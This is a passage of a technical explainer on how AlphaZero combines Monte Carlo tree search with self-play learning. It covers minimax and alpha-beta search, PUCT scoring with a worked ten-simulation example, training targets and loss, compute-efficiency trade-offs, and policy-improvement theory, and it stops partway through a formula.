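# Lookahead search inside AlphaZero's training loop: how planning and learning combine, and what it costs in compute

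## Game search, learned evaluation and the measures used

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, then beat the strongest existing programs in all three. It played millions of games against itself (self-play), and a neural network learned from those games to predict good moves and eventual winners. Before every move, in both training and matches, the program searched through possible continuations.

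The design came from AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) states that lookahead search inside the training loop gave "rapid improvement and precise and stable learning". This is a causal claim about one part of a system that also included a deeper type of network, millions of games and specialised processors. Judging it requires knowing how programs search games, how they learned before 2017, and how "rapid" and "stable" might be measured.

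### Searching a game tree

The possible continuations of a game such as chess form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and the branches end in wins, draws and losses. In a tree two moves deep, suppose the first player can choose move *a* or move *b*, and the opponent has two replies to each. The final positions are worth 3 and 6 to the first player after *a*, and 2 and 9 after *b*. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the first player, so *a* leads to 3 and *b* leads to 2. The first player should therefore choose *a*, even though the highest value is under *b*, and the root is worth 3. This procedure, called minimax, takes the maximum value at the player's own turns and the minimum at the opponent's.

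Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has calculated that *a* guarantees 3, it turns to *b* and finds the reply worth 2. It then stops without examining the 9, because *b* can no longer be worth more than 2. Plaat (2020) works through a similar tree in the textbook *Learning to Play* and derives the general saving. With *w* moves per position and a depth of *d*, minimax visits *w^d* end positions. Alpha-beta can visit as few as *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 if it examines the best moves first. For ten moves and six turns, that means 1,999 positions instead of a million, so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time. With the worst ordering, it saves nothing. Strong programs come close to the best ordering, since the first move they examine is the best one at more than 90% of positions.

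Even with that saving, programs cannot search whole games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. These figures give more than 10^123 possible sequences in chess and more than 10^359 in Go. Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is ahead. The classic form is a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and king safety. Stockfish, the best-known conventional engine (a chess program that runs alpha-beta search on ordinary processors), used this form until its developers adopted a neural evaluation.

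Nobody found a good formula of this kind for Go. From 2006 on, Go programs improved by using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play instead of covering them all. Each pass, called a simulation, descends from the root to the edge of the tree built so far and adds a new position. In the original method, the program then plays random moves from that position to the end of the game, which is called a rollout, and uses the result to update the average for every move along the path.

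The choice of where to descend has to balance success so far against neglect. A common rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest *W/n* + *C*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *W* is the number of wins through that move, *n* its visits, *N* the visits to its parent and *C* a constant. Suppose *a* has won 48 of 80 simulations and *b* 10 of 20, with *C* set to 1. The scores are 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 for *a* and 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98 for *b*, so the next simulation goes to *b*, the move with the worse record. (AlphaZero's variant, PUCT, also weights the bonus by a probability from the network.)

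Random play can mislead such a search at first. In the small tree, random replies give *b* an average of 5.5 and *a* only 4.5. As simulations accumulate, the search visits the opponent's stronger replies more often. Once nine in ten visits go to the best reply, the averages are 2.7 for *b* and 3.3 for *a*, which correctly ranks *a* higher. Silver and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that the method converges to optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit. In practice, it had brought Go programs to strong amateur level.

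### Policy, value and policy iteration

A policy gives a probability to each legal move in a position. A value is a number, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, that predicts the result for the player to move. A good policy lets a search ignore most moves, and a good value lets it stop early. For example, one evaluation by AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with a strong policy network and used 15,000 times less computation.

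Policy iteration is a classic way to obtain both. It evaluates the current way of playing, uses those evaluations to improve it, and repeats. Suppose both players in the small tree start by moving at random. The first evaluation gives 4.5 for *a* and 5.5 for *b*. The first player then switches to *b*, and the opponent settles on the replies worth 3 after *a* and 2 after *b*. The second evaluation uses these replies, so the first player switches to *a*, and further rounds change nothing. Two rounds are enough to find the minimax answer, although the first round made the first player's choice worse.

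No program can visit every position in chess or Go, so it can only approximate the two steps of policy iteration, evaluating a policy and improving it, and errors in one step carry over into the other. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as approximate policy iteration that uses MCTS for both steps. The search turns the network's policy into a stronger one, games played with the stronger policy supply the evaluation, and the network learns to reproduce both the stronger policy and the evaluation.

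### Learning and search before 2017

Programs were learning from their own searches more than half a century before AlphaZero. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program moved its evaluation of a position towards the value that a minimax search returned one full turn later (Veness, Silver and colleagues, *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, 2009). The program reached human amateur level, but Samuel had tied its evaluation to material rather than to the result of the game, which held it back.

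Bootstrapping means learning one estimate from a later estimate, and methods that do this from move to move are called temporal-difference learning. Their great success was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, which started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (1994) that the program reached a strong intermediate level with a raw description of the board, and came very close to the best human players with hand-crafted features added. The original version looked only one move ahead.

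TD-Gammon's method did not transfer to chess. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap* (1999), gave several reasons why it suited backgammon. TD-Gammon could play several hundred thousand games, small changes on the board make small changes in the evaluation, and the dice make the games vary. In chess, a single tactical detail can overturn an assessment, and a deterministic program playing itself tends to repeat much the same game.

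KnightCap, a chess program by Baxter and colleagues, combined temporal-difference learning with deep search by adjusting the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line found. Starting with sensible piece values and zero for everything else, it rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games on an internet chess server. A copy that learned from 600 games of self-play scored only 11% against the version that had played outside opponents. Baxter and colleagues explained that self-play can also turn up positions the program misjudges, but not the kinds that matter in strong play against others. Stronger opponents on the server had forced KnightCap into those kinds of positions.

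Veness and colleagues got much better results from self-play by changing what the program learned from its search. Their method, TreeStrap, took its targets from a search of the current position, so the targets no longer depended on the quality of the opponent's next move. It also updated every position in the search tree. The team compared methods on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%. Every method started with random weights and trained under the same time limits.

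| Method | What it learned from | Best Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | Current search, all positions in the tree | 2157 |
| TreeStrap with minimax | Current search, all positions in the tree | 1807 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | Current search, root position only | 1362 |
| TD-Leaf (KnightCap's method) | Search after the next moves, one position | 1068 |
| Untrained | Nothing | 250 |

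These ratings hold only within that tournament, but the gaps are too large to be noise. Most of TreeStrap's lead over KnightCap's method came from using the whole tree, since RootStrap, which had a better target but used only one position per search, gained less than 300 points. Time spent on learning updates also counted against the program's thinking time, so the lead did not come from extra computation. All the trained versions used search, so the experiment compares ways of learning from search but does not show how a program without search would have done.

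AlphaGo Fan, the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, took another route. A policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions, and it correctly predicted 57% of moves in unseen positions. A copy of that network then improved through policy-gradient self-play. It played whole games without search, drawing moves from its own probabilities, and training then made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved copy won more than 80% of games against the original and 85% against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Finally, a separate value network learned to predict who would win when the improved policy network played itself.

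AlphaGo used full search only during play, when MCTS combined its policy and value networks with fast rollouts. Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained on human moves guided the search better than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was stronger without search. They presumed this was because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while the policy gradient concentrates on a single best one.

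AlphaGo Lee, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, kept most of this design but trained its value network on fast self-play games by the complete AlphaGo, including its search. The team repeated this step several times. Search had therefore begun to enter the training loop before AlphaGo Zero, but only for the value network. Both versions ran on many machines during play. AlphaGo Fan used 176 graphics processors, and AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks.

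### Why self-play learning looked fragile

A program that learns by playing against itself has an opponent that changes whenever it does, so it can keep beating its latest version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that always trains to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Neural networks can also forget, because the same weights serve all positions. If current games no longer reach some type of position, training on the others can erase what the network learned about it. AlphaGo's policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to avoid a related problem, overfitting to the current opponent.

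When AlphaGo's value network was trained on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network can memorise games without learning to judge positions. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

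Another theoretical concern is the "deadly triad", which Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) discuss in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. The triad consists of function approximation (one network evaluates all positions, so correcting one estimate shifts others), bootstrapping, and off-policy data (the training games follow a different policy from the one being evaluated, for instance because they include deliberate random moves). Each is fairly harmless alone, but when all three are combined, an overestimate can raise the targets for other positions, which feed back into the original estimate, with too little new evidence to correct it.

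It is doubtful how far this applies to AlphaZero, because its value target is the final result of the game and involves no bootstrapping. AlphaZero's stability might therefore come partly from that target as well as from the search. The triad also does not always cause harm. Boige and colleagues combined all three ingredients without tree search and saw no divergence in 20 training runs on each of two small games.

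### Stability, sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Learning is stable if strength rises without collapses or cycles and if repeated runs agree. A smooth strength curve from a single run is evidence only for the first condition. A learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors would also appear to improve steadily if each version were rated only against the previous one. A convincing test therefore needs several runs and opponents from outside the learner's own sequence of versions.

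"Rapid" is more ambiguous, because it can refer to sample efficiency, the strength gained per self-play game or position, or to compute efficiency, the strength gained per unit of computation, including search. Improving one can worsen the other. A search of 800 simulations may make each game more instructive, but it also makes each game take roughly 800 times as much computation to play.

Suppose two programs reach the same strength by playing games of 80 moves. One searches with 800 simulations per move, each using one network evaluation, and needs 10,000 games. The other plays directly from its policy, using one evaluation per move, and needs a million games. Training on the positions also takes compute. Boige and colleagues count a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, as three evaluations, so learning once from a position takes about four.

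| | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Games needed | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Positions | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Evaluations to play the games | 640 million | 80 million |
| Cost of learning, in evaluations | 3.2 million | 320 million |
| Total | 643 million | 400 million |

The program with search is a hundred times more sample-efficient but needs 1.6 times as much computation. At these rates, each position takes 804 evaluations with search and 5 without, so search reduces total computation only if it cuts the number of games by a factor of more than about 160. That threshold depends on how often training reuses each position. With ten passes over every position, the figures are 840 and 41, and a factor of about 20 is enough.

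## How AlphaZero's training loop works, step by step

AlphaZero's training runs two jobs at the same time. One plays games, using the current network and a tree search to choose every move. The other trains the network on the finished games and sends the updated weights back to the job that plays. AlphaZero took this loop from AlphaGo Zero with a few changes, so most of the details apply to both programs.

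DeepMind described AlphaZero in two papers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) gave a first account. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) gave the final one and added pseudocode, an outline of the program in simplified code. In *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), erenon posted a copy online. The settings in that copy match those that Matthew Lai, one of the developers, gave in *Alphazero news* (2018), a chess forum thread.

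### One network with two outputs

The network takes a position *s* and returns both a policy *p* and a value *v*, written (*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*).

In chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares. Twelve grids mark where each side has each type of piece, and two more record repetitions. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and the seven before it, 112 in total. The last seven grids hold the side to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The Go input needs only 17 grids and also includes earlier positions, because the rules forbid repeating a position and the stones on the board do not show which moves would do so.

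A shared body processes this input. In AlphaGo Zero, it begins with a convolutional layer, which computes new features for each point from the 3 × 3 area around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Either 19 or 39 residual blocks follow. Each block applies two more convolutions and adds the result to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input. AlphaZero uses the same architecture for all three games.

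Two small "heads" turn the body's features into predictions. In chess, the policy head scores 4,672 possible moves, 73 from each of the 64 squares: 56 queen-like moves, 8 knight moves and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The value head reduces the same features to one number between −1 and +1.

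AlphaGo Lee used two separate networks without residual blocks. To measure what the new design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million games from a finished AlphaGo Zero run, with separate or shared bodies and with or without residual blocks. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo, and sharing the body added around another 600. One shared pass takes less computation than two separate ones, but the team thought it mattered more that features serving both predictions tend to be more general. Because all four networks learned from the same games, these gains came from the network alone. Search in the training loop therefore doesn't fully explain AlphaGo Zero's lead over earlier versions of AlphaGo.

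### One simulation

For every legal move from every position in the tree, the program stores a prior *P*, a visit count *n*, a total value *W* and an average value *Q* = *W*/*n*. Each simulation uses these numbers to find a new position and then updates them.

It starts at the root and descends by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest PUCT score:

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The first term is higher for moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits others. After many visits, the choice depends mostly on *Q*.

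The older UCT rule gives an unvisited move an infinite bonus, so the search must try every legal move once before it can repeat any. Under PUCT, the search can put off trying a move with a low prior. PUCT is a variant of a rule from Rosin's *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, which studies repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs when a predictor suggests in advance which ones are good. The predictor may be wrong, so the rule has to combine its suggestions with exploration.

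In the pseudocode, *c* grows with the visit count *N*. It equals 1.25 plus the natural logarithm of (*N* + 19,653)/19,652, which is about 1.29 after 800 visits and 5.2 after a million. This growth barely matters in training, but it makes very long searches during matches explore more widely.

The descent ends at a leaf, a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates the leaf once, giving a policy that supplies the priors for its moves and a value that serves as the estimate for the leaf itself. The moves' visit counts start at zero. If the game is already over at the leaf, the program uses the actual result instead. It uses no rollouts.

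Finally, the program carries the leaf's value back to the root. It adds one to the visit count of each move along the path and adds the value to that move's total, reversing the sign at every ply (one player's turn). For example, a simulation might follow a White move, a Black reply and another White move, reaching a position that the network values at +0.5 for Black, who moves next. White's second move then receives −0.5, Black's reply +0.5 and White's first move −0.5. Each *Q* therefore measures a move's value to the player choosing it, so the search can take the highest score at every level. This has the same effect as minimax's alternation between maximum and minimum.

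Unlike minimax, the search averages the leaf values below a move. Silver and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that this suits neural networks, which can misjudge individual positions badly. Many of these errors cancel out in an average over a large subtree, while alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the root. They did not test this possible explanation separately.

Each simulation is meant to use the results of the previous one, but neural network hardware works best on many positions at once. AlphaGo Zero therefore runs several simulations in parallel and evaluates positions in groups of eight. To keep the simulations from all following the same path, the program temporarily counts each unfinished one as a loss. The *Alphazero Primer* from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that builds on AlphaZero's design, explains that some simulations still reach the same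 position and waste space in the group.

### Ten simulations by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every simulation through A returns −0.2, through B +0.4 and through C 0, from the point of view of the player to move at the root. In a real search, these values would change as the tree grew deeper. Unvisited moves have a value of 0, and *c* is 1.5. Braun (2026) used the same constant for an AlphaZero-style chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*.

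At the first step *N* is 0, which would remove every bonus, so √*N* counts as 1. The scores are then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. The search visits A and gets a value of −0.2. At the second step A's score falls to −0.2 + 0.9/2 = 0.25, below B's 0.45.

| Simulation | √*N* | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Visits to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.150 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
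| 2 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.150 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.436 | 0.718 | 0.212 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.579 | 0.660 | 0.260 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.300 | A | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 2.24 | 0.471 | 0.652 | 0.335 | B | 2, 4, 0 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 0.535 | 0.620 | 0.367 | B | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.397 | B | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 0.649 | 0.582 | 0.424 | A | 3, 6, 0 |
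| 10 | 3.00 | 0.475 | 0.593 | 0.450 | B | 3, 7, 0 |

The search policy is each move's share of the visits, (0.3, 0.7, 0). The network's prior made A twice as likely as B, but after ten simulations B is more likely than A. Drawing a move from the prior gives an expected value of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, and drawing it from the search policy raises that to 0.22.

C's probability in the search policy is zero because it received no visits, not because the search evaluated it as a bad move. The first ten simulations would be the same even if C led to a forced win. With these numbers, the search first visits C on the fifteenth simulation.

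In a search this short, the starting value of unvisited moves can affect which moves get tried. According to Lc0, AlphaZero gives unvisited moves a value of 0, which means a draw on the scale from −1 to +1. The pseudocode appears to use a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest possible value. On that scale the three leaf values become 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. With the same priors and constant, the search does not try B until the fifth simulation, and the final visit counts are 5, 5 and 0. Braun's program starts an unvisited move somewhat below the value of its parent position, so that untried moves in a winning position are not valued as draws.

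### Choosing a move in self-play

If the prior gives a good move almost no probability, the search may not explore it, and training on the search policy will then reduce its prior further. AlphaZero counters this by adding random noise to the priors at the root before each training search. Each move's new prior is 75% of the network's probability plus 25% of a random probability. The random probabilities add up to 1 across the moves and come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Lower values concentrate the noise on fewer moves, which suits games with more possible moves.

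Suppose the noise in the example is 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C. The priors become 0.475, 0.25 and 0.275, and the search now visits C on its second simulation. If C turned out to be strong, its rising *Q* would attract more visits; otherwise the search would soon favor other moves.

After the search, the program picks a move with probability proportional to *n*^(1/*τ*), where *n* is the move's visit count and *τ* is the temperature. If move A has 3 visits and move B has 7, a temperature of 1 gives them chances of 30% and 70%. At 0.5 the chances are about 15.5% and 84.5%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the chance of playing B approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game and close to zero after that. AlphaZero's pseudocode has the same 30-move limit, although the 2017 paper says only that the program chose moves in proportion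 to their visits.

Random choice prevents the repetitive self-play games reported for KnightCap. But it also means AlphaZero sometimes plays a move that its search rated lower, and the result of the game then reflects that weaker play. In match evaluations, it plays the most visited move.

AlphaGo Zero then reuses part of its search tree. If it plays B, the position after B becomes the new root and keeps all the statistics below it, while the program discards the branches under A and C. The published AlphaZero pseudocode instead builds a new tree for every move. Braun's program keeps 60% of the visits in the retained part, so that old statistics help the new search without dominating it.

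AlphaGo Zero resigned when both the root's value and that of its best move fell below a threshold, which saved computation on lost games. Resigning a winnable game would wrongly label it as a loss. To keep such mistakes below 5%, the team turned resignation off in 10% of games and checked how often the player who would have resigned went on to win. AlphaZero scores chess and shogi games as draws if they exceed a maximum length, which is 512 moves in the pseudocode.

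### From a finished game to training data

Suppose White was to move in the example, played B and eventually won. The program stores the position, the search policy and the result as (*s*, *π*, *z*), with *π* = (0.3, 0.7, 0) and *z* = +1. The next position, with Black to move, has its own search policy and *z* = −1. The sign of *z* alternates through the game, and after a draw *z* is 0 for every position. As Boige and colleagues note, the search policy is available as soon as each search ends, but the result is known only when the game ends, so the program has to hold the positions until then.

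The game's result is a crude label for each position. If White wins after being in a losing position for most of the game, all of White's positions still receive +1. The network can still learn from these labels because similar positions turn up in many games, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean result. If White wins six out of ten such games, draws three and loses one, the best prediction is 0.5.

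Finished games go into a buffer, which held the latest 500,000 games in AlphaGo Zero and holds a million in AlphaZero's pseudocode. For each training step, AlphaZero draws 4,096 positions uniformly at random from this buffer. Drawing from many games keeps a batch from filling with nearly identical consecutive positions from the same game.

The buffer must hold varied games without keeping outdated ones for long. Silver and colleagues report that the 2017 chess run produced 44 million games in nine hours. At that average rate, a buffer of a million games would cover only about 12 minutes, so the network would always learn from games played by very recent versions of itself. This limits the mismatch between the policy that produced the data and the one being trained, which is one ingredient of the "deadly triad".

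The same run used 700,000 training steps, or about 2.9 billion sampled positions. If its games lasted 80 moves on average, they contained about 3.5 billion positions, so the network trained on each position less than once on average. The program ran 800 simulations to produce each position, but learning from it took only about as much computation as three network evaluations. Braun had far less hardware and chose to train on each new position about four times on average.

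### The loss and its gradient

Training reduces a loss with three parts:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *λ*‖*θ*‖²

The first part is the squared error of the value. The second is the cross-entropy between the search policy and the network's policy, summed over all moves *a*, and it is smallest when the two agree. The third is weight decay, the sum of the squares of the network's weights *θ*, multiplied by 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

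In the example, the cross-entropy is −(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3), or about 1.00. It would fall to 0.61 if the network's policy matched the search policy exactly. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and White won, the squared error would add 0.81.

To see how training changes the policy, consider the raw score *ℓ*ₐ, or logit, that the policy head computes for each move. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

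*p*ₐ = exp(*ℓ*ₐ) / Σ exp(*ℓ*_b)

Here the sum runs over all moves *b*. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the search policy adds up to 1, turns the cross-entropy into log Σ exp(*ℓ*_b) − Σ *π*ₐ*ℓ*ₐ. Its derivative with respect to *ℓ*ₐ is simply *p*ₐ − *π*ₐ. For the three moves this gives

(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) − (0.3, 0.7, 0) = (0.3, −0.4, 0.1)

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of A and C and raises that of B. Subtracting these amounts from the logits would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. A real training step instead changes the network's weights, using a gradient averaged over 4,096 positions, so its effect on any one position is usually much smaller. Because the network uses the same weights for every position, training on this one also changes its priors in positions that no search has visited.

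The network could instead learn to predict only the move with the most visits. In the example, this target would treat A and C as equally wrong, although the search visited A three times and never visited C. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, argued that visit shares make a better target because they penalise the network less for confusing two moves of similar strength. In the board game Hex, a network that learned from visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger than one that learned only the chosen move, though both predicted the search's choice about equally well.

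AlphaGo Zero gave the value error and the cross-entropy equal weight. When Silver and colleagues trained the same network on human games, they cut the value error's weight to a hundredth to avoid the overfitting that AlphaGo's value network had shown on such games.

### Returning the network to self-play

Both programs save a new version of the network every 1,000 training steps. In AlphaGo Zero, each new version played 400 games against the best one so far, with 1,600 simulations per move, and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. That threshold corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo, and an equally strong network would pass only about 2% of the time. The better network, as decided by this test, then generated the next 25,000 self-play games.

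AlphaZero has no such test. Each of its 5,000 self-play workers loads the latest version of the network before every game. In the nine-hour chess run, a new version became available about every 46 seconds on average.

The test may have helped keep AlphaGo Zero's training stable, since it prevented a network that had suddenly become worse from generating data. Later programs suggest that the loop can work without it. Anthony and colleagues wrote that such tests would have taken too much computation and that they had not needed them, and Braun's program also publishes its routine updates without a match. Search remains a possible explanation for stable learning, along with the fixed game results, the large buffer and the gradual reduction of the learning rate.

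At the start of training the network's weights are random, so its priors and values are close to meaningless. The only reliable information comes from the rules of the game, which determine the results of finished games and of simulations that happen to reach the end of a game. Training spreads this information to earlier positions. Once the network can recognise some winning positions, the search can steer towards them from several moves away, and the results of those games are then used to train the network on the earlier positions.

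### How search and learning correct each other

The prior narrows the search, which matters most in games with many legal moves. Anthony and colleagues measured this in Hex by adding a trained policy network to a search with 10,000 simulations. With the network, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without it. Evaluating the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the simulations of the plain search raised its score only to 56%, so adding the network helped far more than spending the same time on extra simulations. These results are for strength at play time, but in training the same effect means that each search can produce a better target for the network.

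The value network replaces rollouts, so a simulation can stop at the leaf. The search therefore depends on the network's evaluations, including any errors in them. When those evaluations are accurate, the search can correct the prior. In an example from Braun, the network gives a high prior to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts visits to a safer move. If the network still evaluates the position as safe after that reply, averaging more of its evaluations will not reveal the danger.

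Finished games can correct this kind of error. Suppose the network overrates a certain type of attack. The search will steer towards positions with that attack, the program will lose more of those games than it predicted, and training will lower its estimates of those positions. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the program avoids the positions it underrates and rarely learns how they would have turned out. Root noise and random move choice still lead it into some of them.

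### What changed from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaZero had to handle games with draws and without Go's symmetrical board. The team also simplified the loop.

| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| What the value predicts | Chance of winning | Expected result, including draws |
| Board symmetries | Rotations and reflections in training and search | None |
| Network used for self-play | Best so far, after a 55% test match | Latest version |
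| Search settings | Tuned for Go | The same for all three games |
| Simulations per training move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |

Maximising the expected result rather than the chance of winning changes which moves the program plays. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw and another wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second move, because the first has no chance of winning. AlphaZero plays the first, because a draw is worth 0 and the second move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

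Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight equivalent versions of each position. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during search it evaluated each position in a randomly chosen orientation so that errors tied to a particular orientation would average out. Chess lacks these symmetries because pawns move only forwards and castling differs on the two sides. AlphaZero did not use the extra training data, even in Go, so that one method could serve all three games.

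The AlphaGo Zero team tuned its search settings with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except for the root noise and the learning-rate schedule. AlphaZero's success in three quite different games with shared settings is some evidence that the training loop does not need careful tuning for each game.

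Halving the number of simulations roughly halves the computation per training move. The team made this change together with the others, so we cannot tell from comparing the two programs how the smaller search affected learning.

### Expert Iteration, the same idea from another group

Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, independently developed nearly the same method and called it Expert Iteration. Their first version, which had only a policy network, appeared after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before its publication. They call the tree search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

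This feedback separates both methods from earlier work in which a network learned from search only once. Silver and colleagues mention a system for Atari video games that trained a network on the output of MCTS but never used the network in the search. The network therefore learned from a search that stayed the same throughout training.

Anthony and colleagues had about 100,000 times less training computation than AlphaGo Zero, and their method, Expert Iteration, learned faster in Hex than a policy-gradient method without search. To save computation, they let the apprentice network play the training games without search, took one position from each game, and ran the expert search only on those positions. They trained their value network on the results of the apprentice's games because playing enough games with the expert would have taken too much computation. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero,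 search provides the policy targets and chooses the moves, so it determines which positions the network trains on and which game results it learns to predict. Expert Iteration used search in training only to provide policy targets, and its success in Hex shows that a program can learn from search without using it to choose moves in the training games.

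## Theory: why search gives the network a better target

Expert Iteration and AlphaZero both train a network to copy a search that the same network guides. Copying helps only if the search's policy is stronger than the network's own. According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on two factors. The gap in strength between the search and the network limits what one round of training can gain, and the accuracy of the copy determines how much of that gain the network keeps. Most of the theory concerns the gap, particularly the conditions under which a search is guaranteed to produce a better policy than the network that guides it.

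### The policy improvement argument

For a player following a given policy, let *Q* be the expected result of playing a particular move and then returning to that policy. The value of a position is the average of *Q* over the policy's move probabilities. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term greedification for a change of policy that raises this average in some position and lowers it in none. If the *Q* values are exact, greedification cannot lower the expected result of the game.

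The proof replaces the old policy one move at a time. Playing the new policy for one move and the old one afterwards is at least as good as playing the old one throughout, which is what the condition on *Q* means. Playing the new policy for two moves is then at least as good as playing it for one, because the same comparison applies in whatever position the first move reaches. Repeating this to the end of the game replaces the old policy completely, and no step lowers the expected result.

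This argument depends on accurate value estimates. In the ten-simulation example, moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search estimated their values as −0.2, +0.4 and 0. Suppose the network has overlooked a refutation of B, whose true value is −0.5. The true expected value is then −0.27 under the prior and −0.41 under the search policy (0.3, 0.7, 0), so training on the search policy makes the network worse.

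With too few simulations, search can also produce a worse policy than the network's, even when every value is exact. If the example's search had stopped after one simulation, its policy would have been (1, 0, 0), which is worth −0.2, compared with 0 for the prior. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case with two simulations. Three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its policy is worth 0.2. A search that examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one is worth 0, because it never examines the third move, the only good one.

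In self-play, the opponent changes too. In the small tree, the first round of policy iteration switched the first player to *b*, which was correct against random replies but worse than the original choice against the opponent's improved replies. The next round corrected this because the opponent's replies, the last decisions in the game, had stopped changing.

### Why look further than one move

Looking one move ahead with exact values is enough to improve the policy, so the argument does not yet explain why a deeper search should help. To explain this, Oren and colleagues consider the best possible play within a set of positions, such as those in a search tree, using the old policy's values for positions outside. They prove that the resulting policy is worth at least as much as the best move found by looking one move ahead. If play that leaves the set can never return to it, no other change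 confined to those positions does better. Chess does not always meet this condition, because play can leave a search tree and re-enter it when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

The theorem applies to a single decision-maker with exact values at the edge of the set. AlphaZero's search only approximates the best play, and its values at the edge are estimates from the network. Still, the result shows that a tree search can combine several moves that the current policy would rarely play in sequence, while a one-move lookahead evaluates each move as if the current policy took over right after it.

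### What the visit counts approximate

AlphaZero does not calculate its target directly from the values. It uses visit shares, which result from PUCT, a rule that its designers adapted by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that these shares approximately solve a well-defined problem: maximise the expected value minus a penalty for leaving the prior. For a policy *y*, the quantity to maximise is

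Σ *y*ₐ*Q*ₐ − *λ* Σ *P*ₐ log(*P*ₐ/*y*ₐ)
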